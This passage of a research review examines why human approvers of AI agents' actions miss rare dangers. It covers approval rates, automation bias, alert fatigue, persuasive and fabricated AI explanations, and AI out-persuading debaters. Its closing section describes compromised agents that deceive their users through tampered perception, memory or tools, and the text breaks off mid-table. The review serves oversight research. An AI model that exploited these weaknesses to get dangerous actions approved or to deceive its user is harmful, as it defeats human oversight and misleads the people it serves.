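All of this depends on the reviewer roughly knowing the base rate. Lijo shows that, for any shape of detection curve, someone who underestimates the danger will check the same amount or less, and checking less means working faster and missing more. Under the exponential curve, underestimating the danger tenfold causes nearly five times the loss of overestimating it tenfold, provided the reviewer still checks in both cases. In a small experiment, Lijo had an AI model check figures in briefs written by another model. When Lijo told the checker that the writer made a tenth as many errors as it really did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true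 rate. The checkers were AIs with explicit costs in their instructions, so the result supports the logic of the model more than any claim about people.

### Why an approval rate doesn't measure vigilance

A company that wants to know whether its reviewers are paying attention will probably look first at how often they approve. The share of requests that a reviewer approves is

p × (1 − c) + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

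where f is the false alarm rate. When p is tiny the first term almost vanishes, and c, which measures vigilance, goes with it. The table compares two reviewers who each handle a million requests with an illustrative base rate of 0.001 and false alarm rate of 3%. The inattentive reviewer has the 13.6% catch rate that Anthropic measured in a study of paid testers, while the attentive reviewer's 90% is invented.

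| | Inattentive | Attentive |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Dangerous requests blocked | 136 | 900 |
| Safe requests blocked | 29,970 | 29,970 |
| Requests approved | 969,894 | 969,130 |
| Approval rate | 96.99% | 96.91% |

The inattentive reviewer lets through more than eight times as many dangerous actions as the other, yet their approval rates differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Telling them apart by approval rate would take about 780,000 decisions from each, by the usual sample-size formula (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference). This assumes they have the same false alarm rate. If the inattentive reviewer refused 3.1% of safe requests instead of 3%, perhaps out of irritation, that reviewer would have the lower approval rate and look more careful.

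Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which it takes as a sign that many approve without thinking. They may well do so, but the rate is poor evidence of it, because careful users would also approve about 97% if most commands were safe. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a similar criticism of research on AI-assisted decisions, where accuracy and agreement with the AI can hide a change in how much evidence people require.

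One can measure c directly by planting dangerous requests whose effects are disabled. Fifty are enough to tell these two reviewers apart, since one would block about 7 and the other about 45.

The company also needs the false alarm rate to find out why a catch rate has fallen. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) make this point in *Beyond detection rate* about vigilance research, which has relied heavily on detection rates alone. If catches and false alarms fall together, as in the second row of the sensitivity table, the reviewer has probably raised their threshold. If catches fall while false alarms rise, as in the third row, the reviewer has become worse at telling the groups apart. More time or a clearer display should help the reviewer in the third row, but might do little for the one in the second, who expects no danger.

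Planted requests can make reviewers more cautious. If one in every thousand real requests is dangerous, adding ten planted ones per thousand makes dangerous-looking requests about eleven times as common. A reviewer who noticed this, and who cared about catching the planted requests too, would lower β from 2 to about 0.2 and block far more requests. The test would then overstate how vigilant reviewers are without planted requests, though a company might welcome the extra vigilance.

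Reading time is another possible measure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or that don't get longer as the agent's work becomes more complex. Those are better warning signs than the approval rate, but a reviewer who has correctly learned that an agent is safe will also read faster.

### Learning, accountability and hard requests

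The model leaves out learning. A developer who has seen the same test command fifty times can recognise it in a second, which may leave more time for unfamiliar ones and so slow the fall in the catch rate. But people can also learn to stop looking. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people reviewing agent-written code, found that approvals rose over time while inline comments fell by 28%. The paper leans towards habituation as the explanation, arguing that reviewers whose trust was merely catching up with the evidence would approve more but inspect as closely as before. In Lijo's model, however, a well-calibrated reviewer also checks less as the error rate falls, so the drop in comments is consistent with either explanation.

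The formula also leaves out accountability. It has a single loss, L, and assumes the reviewer cares about all of it, but in practice the loss often falls on someone else. If an employee feels only a tenth of the harm from a disaster but all of the harm from a delay, β rises from 2 to 20 in the earlier example, and the employee allows much more than the company would want. Having to explain each approval to a manager could make the employee more cautious.

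Finally, the model treats all requests as equally hard to judge. An average catch rate of 39% could mean that a reviewer catches every obvious danger and none of the subtle ones, and an attacker would have good reason to send a subtle one. People also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan had an AI model label 125 actions in the roles of three reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 safe and the cautious one 45, so the result of even a well-designed test of vigilance depends on whose labels it uses.

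## Experiments on automation bias, rare dangers and repeated warnings

Years before anyone had to approve an AI agent's commands, psychologists, radiologists and security researchers tested how people respond to rare dangers and repeated messages. They also studied how people's own checking changes when a machine that is usually right is checking too.

### When the monitor is wrong and the gauges are right

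*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The participants were 80 student volunteers, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment of the same design and size in much more detail.

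Each student used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to watch four gauges and a map, and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events over eight flights of about eight minutes each. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It stayed silent for six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and map were always right.

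An error of omission is missing an event because the aid didn't announce it. An error of commission is following the aid's instruction without checking it, or when the gauges contradict it.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events where the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
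| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

On average, students without the aid missed 3% of the six unannounced events, and students with it missed 41%. Skitka elsewhere reports 65% accuracy for the aided students on these events, but the averages imply 59%. The aided students also followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although the same screen showed an accurate gauge or map.

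The aid still improved the overall score by about five events in 100. The aided group got about 11 more of the ordinary events right and, going by the totals, about six fewer of the 12 on which the aid failed. So if a mistake on one of those 12 did more than about twice as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary event, the students would have done better without the aid. In the earlier example of an agent's approver, a missed danger was 500 times as bad as a needless refusal.

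The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing about 81% when it was right 94% of the time. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges tended to make more errors, as did those who believed it made their responses more accurate. A developer who says coding agents make plenty of mistakes may therefore still approve their commands without reading them.

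Both errors can occur when people approve an agent's actions. A user who assumes an action is safe because a permission classifier didn't flag it risks an error of omission, and one who approves a command that plainly doesn't fit the task makes an error of commission.

### Instructions, colleagues and accountability

Skitka's next experiment tested several remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Some learned that they could check the aid's instructions, others learned that they had to, and a third group learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half the crews also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid.

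Only the explanation made a detectable difference. Students who heard it followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed by students with ordinary training. The explanation had no effect on omissions. Students told that they must check followed 3.31 wrong instructions, which was not reliably different from ordinary training, and the "Verify" label had no measurable effect.

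Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for awareness of automation bias. In Skitka's experiment, such awareness helped somewhat, but students who had it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. An approval prompt that tells the user to review the command carefully is similar to the "Verify" label.

The result for pairs is a bad sign for two-person approval. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%, and Skitka found no significant difference between one person and two. If the two students' errors had been independent, as in the earlier calculation for two approvers, pairs would have missed only about 10%, and 48 crews of each kind should have been enough to detect a gap that large. The second student wasn't quite a full reviewer, though, because they also had multiplication problems to work through and couldn't press the buttons. A second approver with other work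 to do would be in much the same position.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the wider literature in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They distinguish automation bias from complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system. Complacency appears when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. They found both problems in experts as well as novices. Simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and they conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. This is consistent with Skitka's results if "prevent" means eliminate, since her best training reduced one kind of error by a third.

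The finding on workload matters most for agents, because the person approving an agent's actions usually has other work to do, and that is when complacency appears. A professional reviewer whose only job is approving requests might do better, but would also see more of them.

Holding people accountable seems to reduce automation bias. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission than the others. Most people who approve their own agent's commands are not held accountable for each decision, at least until something goes wrong.

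The AI policy researchers Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) draw on this literature in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. They argue that automation bias erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system, and in their subtitle they call it the downside of having a human in the loop.

### Rare targets

Vigilance research goes back to the 1940s, but much of it asked people to notice brief signals. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that airport and cancer screeners have a different job, because the image stays in front of them until they choose to move on. Approval prompts are similar, since reviewers can take as long as they want to look for the danger.

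People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with a computer search task. When they cut the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether experts do the same in their ordinary work. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, 50 with a cancer and 50 without, to the normal workload of 14 breast radiologists at an urban hospital. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an added case. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 images in a laboratory,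 in one sitting of about three hours, knowing they were in a study. They missed 12% of the cancers, while the practice had missed 30% of the same cancers in the clinic. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers.

The laboratory and the clinic differed in more than the share of cancers. In the laboratory, finding a cancer changed nothing for a patient, and taking part in a study was unusual for the readers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the gap, since radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real. That's a fair point, but radiologists in a clinic also face interruptions and have a day's work to finish.

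False alarms fell from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic, though the drop could be due to chance. Under the bell-curve model from the previous section, these figures imply a sensitivity of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic, and a higher threshold for reporting a cancer in the clinic. So some of the extra misses may have occurred because readers in the clinic were less able to tell images with cancer from those without, and not only because they were wary of false alarms. The estimate is rough because it rests on 50 cancers and the readers' thresholds probably differed.

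The larger body of experiments suggests that people miss rare targets mainly because their threshold for reporting one rises. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity shifted the threshold towards "nothing there" by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but had no reliable effect on sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets. Professionals and novices did not reliably differ. The size of the shift is less certain than its direction, because small studies tended to report bigger shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked the data needed to include them.

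Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was much larger, by about one standard deviation, when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn from it how rare the targets are. Without feedback the effect shrinks, and in some categorization tasks it reverses. As examples of a category become rarer, people start to include borderline cases they would earlier have left out.

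People who approve agents' actions get lopsided feedback. When they approve a harmless command, they see within seconds that it ran without trouble. A harmful one may do its damage weeks later, or somewhere they never look. Nearly all the feedback they get will therefore suggest that approving was right, so they probably resemble the group with the large shift more than the group without feedback.

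A high threshold may not fully explain why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, a bored approver misses dangers through inattention rather than by weighing evidence against a high threshold, and changing the perceived odds of danger would help only to the extent that it keeps the approver's attention on the task.

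### Why rare-target misses are hard to fix

Many obvious ways to help people find rare targets have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one raised detection of rare targets, and it also raised false alarms. In that one, the researchers inserted bursts of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback.

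Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe more failed attempts to reduce the effect. Showing people which parts of an image they hadn't yet looked at didn't make them search more thoroughly. Filming them improved detection in general but didn't change the gap between rare and common targets. Asking people to pick the item that most resembled a target, whether or not there was one, did remove the effect. But it came back when researchers also asked whether the chosen item really was a target, which is the question that matters in practice.

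Becker and colleagues then tested a gentler version of the bursts by mixing known targets, with feedback, into the ordinary trials. Airports in many countries do something similar, using software that inserts an image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test.

In one of their experiments, 32 students looked for a T or an O among similar letters while a camera tracked their eyes. The hit rate on the ordinary trials rose from 68.0% to 75.6% when the researchers added the known targets. The students looked sooner at letters that resembled the targets they had been tested on, but they didn't inspect more letters or lower their standard for calling something a target.

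That explains a limit the group had found in an earlier experiment with 160 students. When all the inserted targets were Ts, for example, students got better at detecting Ts but no better at detecting Os. Inserting even one O for every four Ts improved detection of Os somewhat.

For agents, this limits the value of planting harmless fakes among the approval prompts. If a company plants only commands that delete files, its reviewers will probably get good at spotting deletions but may be no better at noticing an email that sends a customer list to the wrong address. An attacker who knew which fakes the company used would choose something else. The fakes would have to include each kind of danger at least occasionally, and change as new ones appear.

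Other results are modest too. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, paying more for some targets than others helped people find the rare ones, but rarity still had a stronger effect than reward.

### Alerts that doctors override

Hospitals have long used prompts similar to those that ask people to approve an AI agent's actions. When a doctor orders a drug by computer, the software may interrupt with a warning about an allergy or an interaction with another drug, and the doctor can override it. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed studies of such systems and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts.

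A doctor may be right to override an alert, since many alerts concern a drug combination that the patient has taken safely for years or a risk the doctor has already weighed. The override rate, like an approval rate, therefore counts sound judgements together with inattentive ones.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) came closer to separating the effects of workload and repetition, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder in the same visit, and their acceptance also fell as the share of repeated reminders for the same patient rose. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference, and the study found no sign that clinicians became less responsive to a new alert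 over the months after its introduction. The decline seemed to come from repetition and the number of reminders within a visit. If this carries over to AI agents, asking a user about the same command five times in a session would reduce their attention more than a long working day would.

*Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals whose software used the same knowledge about drug interactions. One hospital sorted the alerts by severity and interrupted doctors only for the more serious ones, while the other displayed all alerts in the same way. Doctors accepted 29% of interrupting alerts at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the other. For the most severe interactions, they accepted 100% and 34%.

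Compliance was 100% for the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers because the software wouldn't let doctors continue with those combinations. The comparison for moderately severe alerts, which doctors at both hospitals could override, is better evidence that sorting helps people pay attention, though the two hospitals may differ in many other ways.

### Permission screens and the brain's response to repetition

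Phone users face requests that look even more like an agent's. In 2012, Android showed a list of permissions before installing an app, and the user could accept them all or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched and interviewed another 25 in a laboratory for *Android Permissions: User Attention, Comprehension, and Behavior* (2012). In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed.

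Fixing inattention may not fix poor comprehension, and vice versa. If more people looked at a screen they couldn't interpret, they would approve actions more slowly and perhaps refuse some at random.

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains while repeatedly showing them security warnings. Activity in the regions that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw the same warning, and fell further with later showings. This weakening of a person's response to a repeated message is called habituation, and it began too early for tiredness to be the cause. The brain's response weakened much less when the warnings changed their appearance from one showing to the next.

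Brain activity doesn't show whether people make safe decisions, so the group went on to test behaviour. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed people over a five-day working week with brain scans and eye tracking, then ran a three-week field experiment in which participants saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their own phones. Attention to the warnings fell over the week but partly recovered between days. In the field, people heeded the warnings less as the three weeks went on, but the decline was much smaller among those whose warnings varied in appearance.

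### How far the findings reach

An agent's approval prompts are repetitive, and dangerous ones are presumably rare, so there is good reason to expect all three effects. Dangerous prompts may well be rarer than the targets in most of these experiments. Caruso and colleagues note that most studies of rare targets used rates between 2% and 5%, and few went below 1%. They also found that bigger drops in prevalence brought bigger shifts, so the laboratory results may understate the problem for someone whose agent proposes something dangerous once in several thousand requests.

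Checking an agent is also harder than checking the flight aid. Skitka's students could have caught every false instruction by glancing at a gauge they knew was accurate. A developer who doubts a command has no such gauge and may have to read a script in another file. If students skipped a check that took a second, developers will probably skip one that takes ten minutes. However, the students had one hand on a joystick and about ten seconds before a gauge reset itself, while an approval prompt stays open until the developer responds.

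An agent can also explain in fluent language why an action makes sense, whereas the flight aid issued bare instructions and the drug alerts use stock phrases. These experiments cannot show how much such an explanation adds to people's tendency to follow an automated recommendation.

The findings on habituation are the hardest to apply to AI agents' approval prompts. Security warnings in the experiments repeated the same words, and varying their colour or layout helped. An agent's prompts each contain a different command, but the frame and the position of the buttons stay the same. People might learn to ignore the frame and still read the command, or they might learn to press the button as soon as the frame appears. Changing the frame would address only the second habit. In a tool that shows hundreds of prompts a day, constantly moving the buttons would also annoy users, who can turn the prompts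 off.

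## Experiments on persuasive AI advice and explanations

Unlike the flight aid in Skitka's experiments, an AI agent usually gives a reason for what it proposes. The reason can help a reviewer notice that something is wrong, which raises sensitivity in the earlier model, or it can make the action easier to accept, which raises the threshold for blocking anything. Most experiments on AI advice have found more of the second effect.

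### Early results on explanations

By 2020, several studies had reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that in each study they reviewed, the AI alone did better than the people it advised, even when they saw its explanations. Because participants would have scored higher by always following the AI, the explanations could have improved their decisions by making them more obedient, without improving their judgement.

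They therefore chose tasks where people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the answer.

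On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and those who saw the AI's answer and confidence score were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time, a drop that could be chance. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations improved people's decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, which the average doesn't show.

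With book reviews, by contrast, explanations helped people reject the AI's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see those mistakes unaided, and that obvious errors may have taught them to rely on the AI less. This is not very reassuring for approvals, where the mistakes that matter most are in requests that look fine.

The group also tried showing people the case against the AI's answer. In a pilot on beer reviews, highlighting the words that supported the opposite verdict made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but it also helped less when the advice was right. Showing the counterargument only when the AI was unsure reduced agreement in those cases but didn't improve final accuracy, since people who doubt an answer still have to work out the right one.

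### Deciding before seeing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argued in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely study each explanation and instead rely on a general impression of how competent the AI is. If so, better explanations won't help much unless something makes people read them.

The 199 participants were shown photographs of meals and asked to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice first, click to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers call these three obstacles cognitive forcing functions. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient.

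| | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| Advice with an obstacle | 57% | 27% |

When the AI gave wrong advice with an explanation, people who would have been right about half the time without help were right 8% of the time. The obstacles recovered a little under half of that loss, but the three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works any better than a 30-second delay. Participants also tended to do worst when the AI was wrong if they liked and trusted the design they were using, which is a problem for any company that chooses its approval screen by user satisfaction.

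Approval software could also have reviewers decide first, by showing them the command and revealing the agent's reason only after they have made a provisional choice. Buçinca's participants could form some judgment of their own before they saw the advice, so this would probably help a developer who can read the command but do little for one who can't.

Forced waits also take time. If an agent makes 240 requests an hour, a 30-second wait on each would add two hours of waiting for each hour of work, so a company could use such waits for only a few requests. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies the idea to plans that an AI proposes for a writing task, which is closer to the work of agents. According to its review of earlier work, too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance.

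### Reasons, sources and fabrications from language models

Language models give reasons for almost everything they say, and they write them better than older systems did. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured how those reasons affect people. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each. Every question had two possible answers and came with a response from a fictitious model called Theta. The researchers had prepared the responses with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some responses included an explanation, some included three links to sources, some included both and some neither.

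Kim and colleagues report how often people agreed with Theta. If rejecting a wrong answer counts as a catch and rejecting a right one as a false alarm, their figures look like this:

| Theta's answer came with | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 22% | 33% |
| An explanation | 17% | 22% |
| Sources | 32% | 27% |
| An explanation and sources | 23% | 20% |

People did worse than chance on the bare answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. The explanation lowered both rates, so it mainly made people more likely to accept whatever Theta answered. Sources alone improved both rates, but when an explanation accompanied them, the catch rate fell back to 23%.

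The explanation also made people less inclined to ask questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without explanation or sources, participants said they would ask a follow-up question 65% of the time, compared with 28% when it gave an explanation. An approver who doesn't want to ask questions is in much the same position as one who is tired, even on the first request of the day.

The benefit of sources is a bit surprising, since 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Some wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. Most of the gain on wrong answers therefore probably came from the minority who clicked, though Kim and colleagues didn't test this by randomly assigning people to click.

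Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with wrong answers 83% of the time when the explanation was consistent, and still 70% of the time when it contradicted itself. The contradictions arose by accident in three of the 12 wrong explanations, so the difference may partly reflect the questions.

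Made-up reasons can make an AI's false claims more convincing. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after seeing an AI's verdict. A false verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a made-up reason raised it by another 0.32. On true headlines, a false verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding a made-up reason lowered it by another 0.72. Most of the effect came from the verdict, and the reason increased it by roughly 40%.

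Participants who said they knew the subject weren't better protected, and fabricated reasons moved them slightly further towards believing false headlines. People were more resistant when the reason, even if true, didn't support the verdict. GPT-3 wrote the text, and current models are far stronger, so their fabrications may contain fewer reasons that don't support the verdict. One of the paper's example trivia items is also mislabelled. It counts "the black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. The error doesn't affect the main results, but it shows that people who label deceptions can be fooled too.

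### Physicians with deliberately wrong advice

Trained professionals resemble many approvers more closely than online volunteers do. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the physicians had access to the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

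Physicians given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on a rubric for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The group with flawed advice put the right diagnosis first in 76% of cases, compared with 91% in the other group. If the errors had no effect on the three cases with sound advice, they lowered scores on the cases with flawed advice by about 28 points, twice the average gap.

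The physicians could choose whether to consult the advice, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. So neither the training nor the freedom to ignore the model prevented the harm.

The trial had no group without AI, which makes the 14-point gap harder to interpret. Part of the gap may exist because the second group didn't get good advice on three cases, and part because the bad advice misled them. Only the effect of the bad advice is automation bias. The errors were also unusually common. A physician who caught one in the first case would have had good reason to suspect the rest, whereas an approver may see hundreds of sensible requests before a bad one.

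### An AI against debate champions

In these experiments, people simply received advice that they could use or ignore. An agent can also argue. The best evidence on how well current models argue comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI trying to change their mind, and rated the proposal again. They didn't know which they were talking to. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

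Compared with a neutral chat, the AI moved people by about 13 points, the debaters by 8.3 and professional canvassers by 6.9. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, which was not reliably better than before. No individual human persuader beat the AI's average once the analysis allowed for chance.

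The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The number of such claims predicted persuasion well across all the groups, human and AI.

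The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied. So a long explanation may win agreement just by containing many claims, and readers seem to be poor at noticing which ones are false.

In these data, the AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders and also hedged less, but adjusting for these differences did not shrink its advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which emphatic wording accounted for part of a model's advantage over people, so the role of confident tone isn't settled. Participants rated the slowed-down AI 7.5 points more human-like than the fast one, but it persuaded them less. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or listening did no better than those who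 relied on facts.

That evidence comes from strangers in a short chat, so it doesn't rule out that manner could affect the trust that builds up over weeks with the same assistant. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) avoided giving their simulated AI any human traits because earlier work had linked such traits to higher trust.

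### From a donation to an approval

Hackenburg's fourth experiment measured actual donations. Participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

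The result shows that text alone can get people to do something that costs them money, and that a current model can be better at this than professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither the AI's conversations nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. In the policy experiments, the AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. This fading is some comfort for political opinions, but a brief effect is enough to get a command approved, because the command runs within seconds.

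The threefold advantage may not carry over to approval prompts. The money was a small bonus, the cause was a good one, and nobody had a duty to check anything. A donation to Save the Children also has no wrong answer, so the experiment could measure how much people's choices changed but not whether they agreed to something they should have refused. An approver, by contrast, has a task of their own and can compare the command on the screen with the agent's account of it.

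Much of the AI's advantage over the canvassers came from larger gifts by those who gave, which have no equivalent in a yes-or-no approval prompt. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers.

The researchers also instructed the model to persuade and gave it about ten minutes, whereas an approval prompt often has a one-line description. Written plans and long sessions are closer to the experiment, because a plan can contain dozens of claims that the developer reads in one go, and in a long session the agent may have been explaining its work for hours. Persuasion can make the most difference on the few requests that a reviewer would otherwise refuse, since the reviewer would approve the rest anyway.

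### When an explanation is cheaper to check than the action

Explanations sometimes help people reject bad advice, and Vasconcelos and colleagues offer a plausible account of when. A person who receives advice can do the task alone, check the advice, or accept it, which takes no effort. On their account, people will check more often if the explanation makes checking easy compared with doing the task, and if a right answer is worth more to them.

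"Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making" reports experiments in which 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, the AI explained its answer by highlighting a path from the start to its chosen exit. When the exit was wrong, the path went through a wall. On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no notable difference to how often people accepted wrong exits. On the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, it reduced wrong acceptances, since following a line is much quicker than solving a maze that large. In later experiments, explanations that were easier to check reduced wrong acceptances more, and so did higher pay for correct answers.

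This would explain many of the disappointing results. Reading an argument about a logic question takes about as much effort as thinking about the question, so people in such experiments gained little by checking. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues for a stricter condition, that an explanation is useful only insofar as it lets a person verify the answer. On that view, explanations are unlikely to help with most tasks, because no explanation makes the answers easy to verify.

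Some approvals should be among the exceptions. Suppose an agent wants to run a long command and explains that it "only removes temporary files". The developer has to work through the command to check this, so the explanation saves no work. A list of the 14 files the command would delete is easier to check, because the developer can quickly see that one of them is the customer database.

The reviewer in the worked model needed 30 seconds on average to find a danger, and so caught 39% of dangers when they had 15 seconds per request. If a checkable explanation cut the average to 10 seconds, the reviewer would catch 78% in the same 15 seconds. Looking would also be worthwhile when as few as 1 request in 36,000 was dangerous, instead of 1 in 12,000. If the explanation merely sounded good, the reviewer would still need 30 seconds on average but would feel less need to spend them.

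Making explanations easy to check isn't quite enough, though. In the mazes, every wrong explanation contained a visible fault, the point where the path crossed a wall. Kim's self-contradictory answers and Danry's illogical reasons also had visible faults, and people rejected those more often. An agent's explanation may have no such fault, as in the earlier example of the agent that mistook a shared database for a private test copy. The reviewer there would learn more from a list of the people who have used the database today.

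## Experiments in which an agent misleads its own user

Unlike the advisers in those experiments, an agent does work for its user, who often sees only the finished result. An attacker who compromises the agent can therefore mislead someone who has already decided to rely on it. Li and colleagues call this agent-mediated deception. To measure how often people notice it, they built HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), a platform where people do realistic jobs with agents that the researchers have secretly compromised. Their February 2026 study recruited 303 participants online.

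### Nine jobs with a compromised agent

The researchers wrote nine scenarios. They tampered with what the agent perceived in five, what it remembered in three, and a tool it acted through in one.

| What the attack altered | The participant's task | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Get cover letters written | Put an odd foreign spelling in a letter |
| Perception | Choose the best candidate from CVs | Overrated one candidate |
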